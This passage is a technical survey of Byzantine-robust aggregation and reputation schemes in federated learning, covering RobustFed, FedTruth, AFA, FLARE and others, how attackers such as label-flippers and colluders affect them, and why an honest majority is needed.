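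RobustFed's condition does not appear in the paper, but one can work it out from the formula for $r_i$. That formula minimises the weighted distance subject to

$$\sum_i e^{-r_i} = 1 .$$

To see this, we add the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero, which gives $D_i = \lambda e^{-r_i}$. Summing over the clients gives $\lambda = \sum_j D_j$, so $e^{-r_i} = D_i/\sum_j D_j$. Under the constraint, as one client's reliability falls towards zero, its term $e^{-r_i}$ takes up the whole sum, which pushes the other reliabilities up.

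The condition penalizes attackers less when they work together. A lone attacker who moves far from the consensus accounts for almost all of the total distance and gets almost no weight. Two attackers at equal distances from the consensus each account for at most half of the total, so neither one's reliability can fall below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however far away they move.

### FedTruth and the choice of weights

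Ebron, Zhang and Yang (2023), in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, generalise the scheme as FedTruth. The server computes each client's share of the total distance, $p_i = D_i/\sum_j D_j$, and turns it into a weight with a decreasing function $g$. They suggest $g(p) = -\log p$, which gives RobustFed's reliabilities, or $g(p) = 1/p$. The server divides the weights by their sum and uses the weighted average of the clients' updates as its own update.

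That division corrects a flaw in RobustFed. Ebron and colleagues point out that RobustFed multiplies each update by its reliability in the final step without rescaling, which can make the combined update too large. If ten clients are equally far from the estimate, each has a reliability of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the model takes a step 2.3 times too long.

The choice of $g$ matters, though the paper discusses it only briefly. With $g(p) = 1/p$ and Euclidean distance, the procedure is exactly the usual one for approximating the geometric median, so this version of FedTruth has the same guarantee.

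The logarithmic version has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, five honest clients average 1.04 and two attackers send −10. If both versions start from the plain mean, as FedTruth may, the version with $1/p$ approaches 1.0, but the logarithmic version settles at about −0.22, which has the wrong sign. If the attackers send −100, the logarithmic version settles at about −10.5, while the other still approaches 1.0.

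This contradicts a theorem in the paper by Ebron and colleagues, which states that if fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the distance between FedTruth's output and the honest mean is at most the greatest distance between two honest clients. In the example, that bound is 0.3, but the logarithmic version's output is 1.26 from the honest mean. Their proof wrongly replaces the greatest distance involving any client with the greatest distance between honest clients.

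FedTruth nevertheless did well in experiments that trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with ten clients per round. Attackers multiplied their updates by ten. Three attackers had no visible effect. With four, training slowed, but the model still reached 80% accuracy after 100 rounds. Krum withstood the same attack without any slowdown in training, but it took far longer to combine updates from large groups. With 1,000 clients, FedTruth combined one round's updates in about five seconds, while the paper's implementation of Krum took 23 hours.

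### Estimating how many clients are bad

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replace the reliability with a probability. For each client they estimate $\pi_i$, the probability that its update is benign. The average of these probabilities also gives an estimate of the share of bad clients,

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i .$$

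If the 20 clients' probabilities of being good add up to 12, the server estimates that eight are bad. Krum and the trimmed mean need the number of bad clients in advance.

The method assumes that benign updates scatter around a common centre in a bell curve. Let $q_i$ be the height of that curve at client $i$'s distance from the centre. The server updates each probability by

$$\pi_i = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{q_i}\right)^{-1},$$

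then recomputes the centre and the spread with the $\pi_i$ as weights, and repeats. A client far out on the curve has a tiny $q_i$ and so a probability near zero. (The published algorithm starts with every $\pi_i$ equal to 1. That makes $\varepsilon$ zero, and no probability would ever change, so a program has to start slightly below 1.)

This procedure approximates a search for the most tightly packed group of $n-f$ updates, which is too slow to run exactly. Karakulev and colleagues prove that the exact search is $(f,\kappa)$-robust with $\kappa = 4\bigl(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\bigr)$. For ten clients and $f=3$, $\kappa$ is 7, slightly better than the bound of 7.9 for the trimmed mean. But the proof does not cover the faster procedure, which may find only a local optimum.

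Karakulev and colleagues trained a model on photographs of everyday objects with 20 clients, eight of them hostile. The hostile clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by four. The model reached about 64% accuracy with the coordinate-wise median and 88% with either Multi-Krum or the Bayesian method. The latter two also tied against a backdoor attack, which trains the model to misclassify images that contain a small pattern. The attack succeeded on 8% of such images under either method and on all of them under the median. Multi-Krum had an advantage here because the experimenters had set it to keep twelve updates, exactly the number of honest clients, while the Bayesian method had to infer that number.

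In another test, the attackers switched between honest and hostile behaviour, with up to 45% of the clients attacking in any one round. The results were about the same. However, none of the attacks was designed to exploit the Bayesian method, so the experiments give little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the formula.

### RobustFed's experiments

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested RobustFed against label flipping, noisy images and a Byzantine attack that adds random noise to the updates. They split the training data randomly and evenly among the clients. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a clothing-image classifier when three of the ten clients are hostile.

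| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | Krum | RobustFed | RobustFed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Random noise in updates | 10.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 90.6 |
| Flipped labels | 79.1 | 77.6 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 80.4 |
| Noisy images | 89.3 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

RobustFed resisted random noise fairly well, but flipped labels reduced its accuracy almost to chance, far below that of plain averaging. The same happened on the other two datasets. RobustFed had given the label-flippers higher reliability scores than the honest clients. RobustFed+ therefore also removes clients with unusually high scores, which restored the accuracy to 80.4%.

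This is a strange way to fix a credibility score, because if the highest scores are as suspicious as the lowest, the score no longer ranks clients by reliability. The server is instead looking for clients with typical scores. Even when nobody attacks, the server would drop about a third of the honest clients if the scores follow a bell curve, because about a third of the scores would lie more than one standard deviation from the middle. That did little harm in these tests, where all the clients had similar data.

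The ordinary median beat RobustFed+ on handwritten digits with flipped labels, reaching 97.8% against 95.6%. A third version, which adds statistics from earlier rounds, performed about as well as RobustFed+ overall.

### Is agreement evidence of reliability?

All these methods depend on an argument that their authors rarely spell out:

1. Clients make their errors independently.
2. Honest clients aim at the same target.
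3. Most clients are honest.
4. Therefore, a client that is close to the consensus is probably reliable.

Agreement between workers is informative only if they answer independently. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and two workers each get it right 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the nine wrong answers at random. They agree in about 38% of cases, and when they do, they are right about 95% of the time. If one copies the other, they always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

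Attackers who coordinate break this premise deliberately, but honest clients can break it too. A bug that inverts every image's pixels will produce the same error on every phone that runs the app, and hospitals that buy the same faulty scanner will make similar mistakes.

RobustFed's results fit this pattern. Its Byzantine attackers, who added random noise independently, received low scores, while its label-flippers, who all mislabelled the same class, received high scores. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that the flippers' updates were extreme enough to shift the estimate towards them. That seems to require the updates to point in roughly the same direction, since independent errors would partly cancel out.

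In crowdsourcing, it is natural to assume that all workers are looking for the same answer, because a photograph of a cat shows a cat to every worker. This assumption is much less natural in federated learning, where the correct update depends on each client's own data. Tahmasebian and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all clients' data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every client draws its examples at random from the same source. Without that assumption, a client may score low only because its data are unusual.

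FedTruth makes no explicit assumption of this kind, and Ebron and colleagues want to keep the contributions of clients with underrepresented data. But it still gives a client less weight the further its update is from the estimated consensus. When they gave each client data almost entirely from one class, with three attackers among ten clients, accuracy fell and training slowed. They attribute this to honest clients whose skewed data led to a bad estimate of the consensus.

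Every method here assumes an honest majority. Tahmasebian et al. and Karakulev et al. require fewer than half of the clients to be adversaries. Ebron et al. assume that attackers control no more than half of the clients selected in a round. Parsa et al. require $2f+2 \le n$, almost the same condition as for Krum. The Bayesian method estimates the number of bad clients, but it still needs this assumption. If seven of ten clients send the same bad update, the method can fit the data by counting the three honest clients as the bad ones.

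The need for an honest majority also depends on how the bad clients err. Suppose two workers always answer correctly and three guess at random among ten answers. The guessers outvote the other two only if all three pick the same wrong answer, which happens in 9 cases out of 1,000. Ties are more common, but over many questions the same two workers keep agreeing, so truth inference can give their answers more weight. A majority of careless clients may therefore do little damage. If the three instead agree on their wrong answers in advance, they win every time, and more questions only raise their scores. It is then impossible to tell from the answers alone which group is honest, because they would look the same if the two groups swapped roles.

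## Reputation carried from round to round

Carrying a client's credibility score from round to round, as a reputation, helps because a single verdict is unreliable. Suppose a filter is wrong about a client in 30% of rounds. If the server takes the majority of 21 verdicts, it is wrong less than 3% of the time. This only works if the filter's mistakes are independent from round to round. The Welsh speaker's updates differ from the others for the same reason every time, so a filter that misclassifies her as an attacker once will probably keep doing so, and her reputation will then make the error look better supported.

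### How Adaptive Federated Averaging reaches a verdict

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, proposed an early and fairly complete reputation scheme called Adaptive Federated Averaging, or AFA. In each round the server labels every client good or bad:

1. It averages the clients' models, weighting each by the client's amount of data times its reputation.
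2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and this average. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It finds the mean, the median and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities.
4. If the mean is below the median, it labels as bad every client whose similarity is less than the median minus $\xi\sigma$. Otherwise it labels as bad every client whose similarity is more than the median plus $\xi\sigma$.
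5. It removes the bad clients, raises $\xi$ by 0.5 and starts again with the rest, until a pass removes nobody.

In the experiments $\xi$ started at 2. It rises with each pass so that the server doesn't keep trimming honest clients.

The server sometimes needs to remove clients for being too similar to the average, because a strong attack can take over the average. Suppose three of ten clients send enormous random vectors. The average is then almost entirely their noise. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so each of the three attackers has a similarity of about 0.58 to the average, while the honest clients are near 0. The mean similarity (0.17) is higher than the median (0), so the server looks for unusually high similarities. The cut-off is about 0.53, so the server removes all three attackers.

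The scheme needs more than half of the clients to be honest, because only then is the median similarity guaranteed to come from an honest client. Even with an honest majority, the server can miss bad clients. Suppose seven honest clients have a similarity of 0.95 and three bad ones have 0.55. The standard deviation is 0.18 and the cut-off is 0.58, so the server catches the three. With six honest clients and four bad ones, the standard deviation rises, which lowers the cut-off to 0.558, and the server barely catches the four. If the honest clients' own similarities had a standard deviation of about 0.05, the four would escape.

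### From verdicts to a reputation

AFA assumes that each client has some unknown probability $\theta$ of sending a good update. The server describes what it knows about $\theta$ with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Every client starts with Beta(3, 3), a hump centred on one half. After $g$ good and $b$ bad verdicts the distribution is

$$\text{Beta}(3+g,\; 3+b), \qquad \text{with mean } \; p = \frac{3+g}{6+g+b}.$$

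The mean $p$ is the client's reputation. The new model is the average of the models that survived the filter, each weighted by $p$ times the client's amount of data.

The server also blocks a client for the rest of training once the probability that the client is good at most half the time, $\Pr(\theta \le 0.5)$, exceeds 0.95. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are whole numbers, this probability for Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) equals the chance of at least $\alpha$ heads in $\alpha+\beta-1$ fair coin tosses. After five bad verdicts and no good ones, the distribution is Beta(3, 8). The chance of at least three heads in ten tosses is $1 - 56/1024$, or about 0.945, which is just too low to block the client.

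| Record | Distribution | Reputation $p$ | $\Pr(\theta\le 0.5)$ | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New client | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.500 | No |
| 5 bad | Beta(3, 8) | 0.27 | 0.945 | No |
| 6 bad | Beta(3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.967 | Yes |
| 20 good | Beta(23, 3) | 0.88 | below 0.001 | No |
| 20 good, then 32 bad | Beta(23, 35) | 0.40 | 0.944 | No |
| 20 good, then 33 bad | Beta(23, 36) | 0.39 | 0.957 | Yes |

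Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five rounds and report an average of exactly 5.0 for several attacks, but their formula needs six. Perhaps they counted rounds from zero. (One passage also gives the threshold as 0.5 instead of 0.95. That can't be what they used, because it would block a new client after a single bad verdict.)

A stronger prior makes reputations change more slowly. If every client started with Beta(10, 10), honest clients would be less likely to be removed after a run of bad luck, but bad clients would stay longer.

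### What the tests found

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA on three image datasets and one of spam emails. They split the data equally and at random among 10 or 100 clients, 30% of which were bad. In the label-flipping attack, the bad clients labelled all their examples as class zero. The table gives the percentage error on handwritten digits.

| Rule | 10 clients, no attack | 10 clients, flipped labels | 100 clients, flipped labels |
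|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.80 | 2.96 | 3.98 |
| Plain averaging | 2.56 | 8.48 | 90.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96 | 78.98 | 4.62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82 | 11.55 | 7.32 |

AFA was the only rule that did well throughout. Multi-Krum's collapse with 10 clients varied widely between runs and didn't happen with 100 clients. Across all 32 combinations of dataset, attack and number of clients, AFA was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. AFA was also much faster. With 100 clients, the server took 0.35 seconds to combine a round's updates, against 4.5 seconds for Multi-Krum.

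AFA blocked every bad client on the digits, the clothing images and the spam data. On photographs of everyday objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset), it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy images with 10 clients, and 2.7% with 100. Accuracy hardly suffered, but the noise was apparently harmless to the model anyway. With 10 clients, plain averaging had an error of 30.0% when the noisy clients were included and 30.1% when they weren't. The noisy clients sent updates much like everyone else's, so a score based on agreement can't detect their poor data.

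The detection figures count only the bad clients that AFA blocked, not the honest clients it blocked by mistake. The experiments also don't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of the filter. A version of AFA without memory might have done nearly as well on accuracy, because the filter already discards bad updates in the round they arrive. Blocking mainly saves communication. When the server blocked 30% of the clients after five of 100 rounds, it saved 28.5% of the traffic.

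### A client that turns after 20 honest rounds

A client that behaves well for 20 rounds and then attacks in every round gets blocked at its 33rd bad verdict. After 100 good rounds, blocking it would take about 125 bad verdicts. An attacker can therefore delay being blocked by behaving well first. A client that alternates between good and bad rounds never gets blocked, since its distribution stays centred on one half.

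A client labelled bad has no weight in that round's model, so the delay does less harm than you would expect from these numbers if the filter keeps catching the bad updates. The harm is greater if the filter misses some, because a client with a reputation of 0.88 counts almost twice as much as a newcomer with the same amount of data, both in the final model and in the first average that the server uses to judge everyone else.

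Muñoz-González and colleagues call their model a hidden Markov model, which usually means that the hidden state changes over time. But their formula only counts verdicts, giving one from round 1 the same weight as one from round 100, which is reasonable for a client whose quality never changes.

The usual remedy is to discount old verdicts. Before adding each new verdict, the server multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1:

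$$g \leftarrow \lambda g + 1 \;\text{ or }\; \lambda g, \qquad b \leftarrow \lambda b \;\text{ or }\; \lambda b + 1,$$

where the first option applies after a good verdict and the second after a bad one. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a verdict counts for about a third after ten rounds. The 20 good rounds are then worth only 8.8 good verdicts. If the rest of AFA stays the same, the server blocks the client after about 16 bad rounds instead of 33. After 100 good rounds it needs about 17 instead of 125, so a long honest record buys hardly any extra time.

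If the memory is too short, the server can never block anyone. The discounted counts cannot add up to more than $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 10 for $\lambda = 0.9$ but only 5 for $\lambda = 0.8$. Five bad verdicts give a probability of 0.945, so with $\lambda = 0.8$ a client would stay below the 95% threshold for blocking no matter how long it misbehaved.

Discounting also makes a client's bad record fade as quickly as a good one. This helps a hospital that has repaired a faulty scanner, but it also helps an attacker who stops attacking for 20 rounds. In AFA, a client can't recover its reputation once the server blocks it, because the server never selects it again and it can't earn good verdicts.

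### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Many systems gradually discount old scores with a moving average, which sets the new reputation to $\rho$ times the old one plus $1-\rho$ times the latest score. With $\rho = 0.95$, a client with a perfect record drops below one half after 14 rounds of zero scores. A client starting from zero also needs 14 perfect rounds to rise above one half. An operator who worries more about attackers than about treating honest clients unfairly may want reputation to fall faster than it rises.

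*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system. Each client starts with a reputation of 0.5, gains 0.05 for a good round and loses 0.15 for a suspicious one. The server compares the reputation with a threshold, normally around 0.5. Clients above the threshold participate fully, clients below half of it are excluded, and those in between have reduced weight, which the paper calls soft exclusion. At a threshold of 0.5, a newcomer is excluded after two consecutive suspicious rounds, and a client with a perfect record after six.

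An attacker can get around this by limiting how often it attacks. Three good rounds make up for one bad round, so a client that attacks in one round out of four keeps its reputation indefinitely. Younesi and colleagues tested an "adaptive" attacker that misbehaves 30% of the time, just above the break-even rate of 25%, and so loses 0.1 of its reputation in ten rounds.

The verdict itself combines three scores:

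- The consistency score compares the client's update with the running average of its own earlier updates. It can expose a client that suddenly changes, but one that has attacked in the same direction from the start looks perfectly consistent.
- The anomaly score measures the distance from the mean of all updates in the round, scaled by how much each parameter varies between clients.
- The behaviour score rewards clients that take part often and respond at regular speed. This penalises a phone with a bad connection, whatever the quality of its update.

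The server adjusts the weights of these scores according to the stage of training and any suspected attacks. It also lowers the threshold when many clients look suspicious, to avoid excluding too many during an attack. If 30% look suspicious, the threshold drops by 0.15, which makes the server more lenient when it may need to be stricter.

The published algorithm doesn't quite match the description. In each round, it recomputes every participating client's reputation from the three scores, overwriting the gains and losses from earlier rounds. It is therefore unclear how much long-term memory the tested system had.

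With 100 clients and the CIFAR-10 photographs, FLARE reached 92.2% accuracy when 5% of the clients sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. At 30%, accuracy fell to 80.0% without the gains and losses and to 76.7% without soft exclusion, so how the server used its scores mattered more than how it updated them.

FLARE did badly against ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients estimate the spread of the honest updates and place their own within it. Remembering a client's past behavior doesn't help when the client looks normal in every round. With 20% attackers, the reported accuracy on the photographs was 29.3%. This number may be wrong, because the paper's detection scores for ALIE have the same digits as the accuracies on all three datasets, which suggests a copying error. But the attack clearly worked, because the model's loss (its error measure) also rose from about 1.5 to 3.8.

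### Newcomers and returning clients

A blocked client may come back under a new name. In AFA it starts again at 0.5, twice the reputation it had when the server blocked it, and can receive six more bad verdicts before the server blocks it again. An attacker that can create names freely could repeat this throughout training. Each return does little harm if the filter works, but blocking no longer saves much communication.

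The server could remove a blocked client's incentive to return under a new identity by giving every new client the reputation of a blocked one. Honest newcomers would then start out distrusted too. That might be acceptable among twelve hospitals, since new members are rare and someone can vouch for them. But phones join all the time, and a low starting score would keep out much of the new data useful for training.

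In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) consider an open system where strangers sign up for training tasks and earn rewards. Their formula for long-term reputation gives past tasks little weight until a worker has completed several, so a newcomer's standing depends largely on the first results. It also makes an established worker's reputation harder to change, which is the opposite of what discounting old results does. They also mention that the system may ask workers for a deposit, which would at least attach a cost to each new identity.

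### An honest client in a bad round

AFA and FLARE require each client's individual update. Under secure aggregation the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it can detect that a round went badly but not which clients were responsible. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2024) has the server penalize every client that took part in such a round.

In FPP, the server asks a sample of clients to test the current model on their own data and report the loss. If the average loss has risen by more than 25% since the last approved model, the server returns to that model. It multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the round by 0.85 if the round failed, or by 1.2 if it succeeded, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with a higher reputation are more likely to be in the next sample.

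An honest client that shares one round with an attacker drops to a reputation of 0.85, and its next successful round restores it fully, because $0.85 \times 1.2 = 1.02$. An attacker that ruins every round it joins falls to 0.20 after ten rounds. But the quick recovery that helps honest clients also helps an attacker that ruins only every second round, which recovers fully each time and never drops below 0.85.

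Honest clients can also lose reputation if attackers are common. With these factors, a client's reputation falls in the long run if more than about 53% of its rounds fail. Suppose the server picks six of twelve clients at random and a single attacker is enough to make a round fail. If there is one attacker, 45% of an honest client's rounds fail, which is below the threshold, but if there are two, 73% fail and its reputation falls. The attackers' reputations fall faster, so the server picks them less often over time, and the honest clients can then recover.

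In tests with eleven honest clients and one attacker sending random noise, FPP reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack. But FPP gives every client the maximum reputation at the start, so a returning attacker would have a clean record. Because the server takes a plain average of the reported losses, an attacker in the sample could also report an enormous loss for a good model. The server would then discard the model and punish the honest clients.

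### Memory does not replace a check on the current update

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, measured what each part of such a system contributes. Their server computes the geometric median of the clients' models and each client's distance from it. A client within a distance of 3 scores 1 for the round, a client beyond 7 scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. Reputation is a moving average of these scores. The server weights each client by its reputation times its current score, so a client beyond 7 has no influence that round, however high its reputation.

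They trained a simple classifier to detect attacks in 5G network traffic, with ten clients, seven of them malicious by their account:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reputation and current score | 98.66 |
| Current score only | 84.77 |
| Reputation only | 78.52 |

Reputation on its own did worst. In the first rounds the server has no history, and attackers can do a lot of damage before their reputations fall. Blanchard and colleagues' proof about fixed weights is consistent with this, since a server that sets the weights before it sees the updates can't limit what a client sends. But reputation added almost 14 points to the current score, the best evidence among these systems that memory helps.

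That evidence deserves some caution. The server uses fixed distance limits, and the right limits depend on the model and the data. When Sheikhi and colleagues raised the upper limit from 7 to 20, accuracy fell to 72.6%. They blame excessive strictness towards honest clients, but under their own formula a higher limit is more lenient because it lets in more distant updates. They also claim that every comparison with another method is statistically significant at the 5% level, but their results table lists p-values as high as 0.73.

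The 70% figure is surprising too, since the geometric median has no guarantee once half the clients are malicious. The malicious clients used various attacks, including flipped labels and random noise, so their updates may have been too scattered to form a consensus of their own. In one attack, called "sybil", existing clients made large disturbances to the model, but no client returned under a new identity. Sheikhi and colleagues also concede that a client could build up trust and then attack selectively. They suggest forgetting factors as future work, although their moving average already discounts old scores.

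### Reputation repeats the filter's mistakes

A reputation built from a filter's verdicts estimates how often the filter accepts a client. After enough rounds the estimate is very precise, but the client may still be bad. Bouchiha and Blanc examined this by comparing the reputations that different filters would produce.

Their own method first replaces each update with an average of itself and its nearest neighbours, giving neighbours with a better reputation more weight as training goes on. Multi-Krum then selects which of the smoothed updates to accept. The worker's score for the round depends partly on whether Multi-Krum accepted it and partly on how close its update was to the others. Reputation starts at 0.5 and is a moving average in which the old value initially has a weight of 0.95. With the recommended settings this weight drops to 0.475 by round 25, so the memory gets much shorter.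 (Taken literally, the formula would bring the weight to zero at round 50 and below zero after that, so a program has to stop the decline somewhere.)

They ran the filters with 20 workers, six of them malicious, and recorded how often each filter rejected malicious and honest workers. They then used these rates to simulate reputations, randomly accepting or rejecting each worker in each round. The table shows some of the final averages for clothing images under a backdoor attack, with data that differed between workers.

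| Filter | Honest workers | Malicious workers |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchiha and Blanc's method | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| AutoDFL | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| DeepSight | 0.97 | 0.76 |

AutoDFL scores each update by how much it improves the model on validation data. A backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so this test often misses it. Under one backdoor attack on traffic-sign images, AutoDFL caught malicious workers only 18% of the time. Bouchiha and Blanc write that malicious workers' reputations reached about 0.85 under AutoDFL, but their table of final reputations has no value above 0.42 for it. The highest malicious value in the table is 0.76, for DeepSight, which looks for suspicious clusters of updates and flagged no workers in these tests. Whichever figures are right, a malicious worker can end up with a good reputation without changing its behaviour.

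The simulation treats each verdict as an independent draw with the same odds for every honest worker. That leaves out the Welsh speaker, who would be rejected far more often than the average honest worker. Honest workers could have an average reputation of 0.82 even if a few were near zero.

The study also tested attacks that start late. Multi-Krum wrongly rejected 7% of honest workers when the attack began in the first round, but 26% when it began in round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc think the delay gives attackers time to blend in, but the filter's fixed quota may be a simpler explanation. They set Multi-Krum to keep 13 of the 20 workers, so it drops seven in every round. During an attack, six of the seven are malicious and one is honest, which is 7% of the 14 honest workers. Before the attack, all 20 behave well and the filter still drops seven. A server that used these rejections to set reputations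 would penalize well-behaved workers only because the filter has to drop seven.

Adding reputation to the neighbour-averaging filter hardly changed how many attackers it caught. The filter already caught 95% or more of them in nearly every test with 20 workers, so reputation could add little.

### Honest majorities and lasting identities

| System | Limit on bad clients | Share in the tests | Identities |
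|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | Fewer than half | 30% | Must last, or blocking fails |
| FLARE | Fewer than half | 5% to 30% | Clients "cannot forge identities" |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | Claims to need none | 70% | Must last, or the history is lost |
| Bouchiha and Blanc's method | Multi-Krum's condition | Up to 30% | Must last; deposits possible |

FLARE states that it assumes lasting identities and an honest majority. The other methods also need lasting identities, because a reputation is useless if a client can drop it by taking a new identity. Hybrid Reputation Aggregation doesn't require the number of attackers as an input, but its geometric median still relies on an honest majority.

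Carrying reputation between rounds makes a failure of the honest-majority assumption worse. In a single round, a dishonest majority can corrupt one update. With AFA, if a dishonest majority consistently gets honest clients labelled bad, the server could permanently block new honest clients after six rounds, so they would stay out even if the attackers later left.

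## What the honest-majority assumption says and why it is needed

The honest-majority assumption limits how many clients may be Byzantine. If the server counts updates from $n$ clients and $f$ of them are Byzantine, the assumption is that

$$f < \frac{n}{2}.$$

The honest-majority assumption fails if even exactly half of the clients are Byzantine. It doesn't require the server to know which clients are honest, or the honest clients to have good data. A client that trains correctly on wrong labels can count as either honest or Byzantine. If it counts as honest, its errors become part of the average that the server is trying to recover, and if it counts as Byzantine, it is one of the $f$ Byzantine clients that the assumption allows.

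### Two worlds with the same messages

Suppose ten clients each send a one-number update. Clients 1 to 5 send $a$ and clients 6 to 10 send $b$. This could have happened in two ways:

- In world A, clients 1 to 5 are honest and the right output is $a$. The other five are Byzantine and have agreed to send $b$.
- In world B, clients 6 to 10 are honest and the right output is $b$. The first five have agreed to send $a$.

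The server receives the same ten messages in both worlds, so it computes the same output $y$. The distances from $y$ to $a$ and from $y$ to $b$ add up to at least $|a-b|$, so in one of the two worlds the error is at least $|a-b|/2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -10$, the server can't guarantee an error below 5.5. The attackers choose how far apart the two values are, so no aggregation rule can guarantee any limit on the error.

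*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves the same thing for training. Each client has a cost function, such as the model's error on its data, and the server looks for the parameters that minimise the honest clients' total cost. The proof uses two clients, one of them Byzantine. The Byzantine client copies the other's cost function and shifts it so that its minimum is slightly more than $2\epsilon$ away. An algorithm that guaranteed an error of at most $\epsilon$ would have to produce parameters within $\epsilon$ of both minima, which is impossible. More rounds of training don't help, because the Byzantine client can answer every request exactly as an honest client with the shifted function would.

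The proof covers deterministic algorithms, but choosing at random doesn't help much either. A server that picks $a$ or $b$ with equal probability is right half the time and off by $|a-b|$ otherwise, so its average error is still $|a-b|/2$.

If six clients send $a$ and four send $b$, a server that assumes an honest majority can choose $a$, because the assumption rules out the case where the four are honest and the six are Byzantine. The messages alone cannot rule out that case. If seven of the ten clients are Byzantine, six of them can form two false groups of three, each as large as the honest group and with messages that agree just as closely.

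### What the proof takes for granted

Methods that claim to work without an honest majority usually drop one of these premises:

- The server has to give one answer. If it may return both $a$ and $b$, one of them is right, and some methods therefore keep several models.
- The server has no outside information. A small set of trusted examples may be enough to tell $a$ from $b$.
- Byzantine clients can send anything and can coordinate. Truth inference can cope with a majority of careless clients if their errors are independent.
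- Nothing limits the distance between $a$ and $b$. If the server clips every update to a length of 2 before averaging, it still can't tell the two worlds apart, but the model moves by at most 2 in a round.

Limiting how much honest clients may disagree doesn't help when half the clients are Byzantine, because each half can agree perfectly within itself and either could be the honest one. With an honest majority, such a limit is still needed to guarantee an accurate estimate of the honest clients' mean. Suppose three clients, one of them Byzantine, send 0, 10 and 20. If the first two are honest, the right output is 5. If the last two are honest, it is 15. Any output is off by at least 5 in one of these cases.

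Liu and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If removing up to $f$ clients from some group of $n-f$ clients can move the group's best parameters by $\epsilon$, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. In the example, removing the client that sent 0 from the first pair moves the mean from 5 to 10, which gives the limit of 5.

If dropping some of the honest clients never moves their answer by more than $\epsilon$, the server can keep its error to at most $2\epsilon$. It examines every group of $n-f$ clients and picks the one whose answer changes least when members are dropped. This is too slow to use, but it shows why the threshold is one half. Any two groups of $n-f$ clients share at least $n-2f$ members. With ten clients and $f=4$, whichever six the server picks include at least two from any given group of six honest clients, and this overlap limits how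 far the two groups' answers can differ. With $f=5$, two groups of five may have no member in common, so this limit no longer applies.

The threshold can be lower than one half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves this for honest clients whose gradients differ more where their average gradient is larger.

### Good raters and reliably wrong ones

Credibility scores based on agreement have a similar problem. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) considers workers who answer yes-or-no questions independently. Worker $i$ is right with probability $(1+\theta_i)/2$, where the reliability $\theta_i$ runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). An accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of 0.6, and an accuracy of 0.2 to −0.6.

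Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right, and three workers each have an accuracy of 0.8. All three say yes with probability 0.512 if the true answer is yes and 0.008 if it is no, which averages 0.26. If their accuracy is 0.2 instead, the two probabilities swap and the average is still 0.26. The same holds for every other pattern of answers, so we can't tell from the data whether the workers' accuracy is 0.8 or 0.2, however many questions they answer.

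The data do reveal how far each worker is from guessing. Code yes as 1 and no as −1, and let $C_{ij}$ be the average product of two workers' answers. Then $C_{ij} = \theta_i\theta_j$, and for any three workers

$$\theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}} .$$

In the example each $C_{ij}$ is 0.36, so the workers' reliabilities are either all 0.6 or all −0.6. Two workers would not be enough, because a product of 0.36 could also come from reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three workers who do not merely guess. To settle the sign, Bonald and Combes must also assume that the reliabilities sum to more than zero, meaning that the workers are better than chance on average.

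This condition does not require most workers to be better than chance. Two workers with an accuracy of 0.95 and three with 0.45 satisfy it, even though the three are worse than chance. Three workers with 0.55 and two with 0.05 violate it, although most of them are better than chance. The method would then reverse every sign and rank the two worst workers as the best.

Scoring also becomes harder as the sum of the workers' reliabilities, $b$, approaches zero. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of questions needed can grow as $1/b^2$, so halving $b$ can quadruple it. In their hard case, two good workers contradict two who are equally far below chance, and the others, who are barely better than guessing, have to break the tie.

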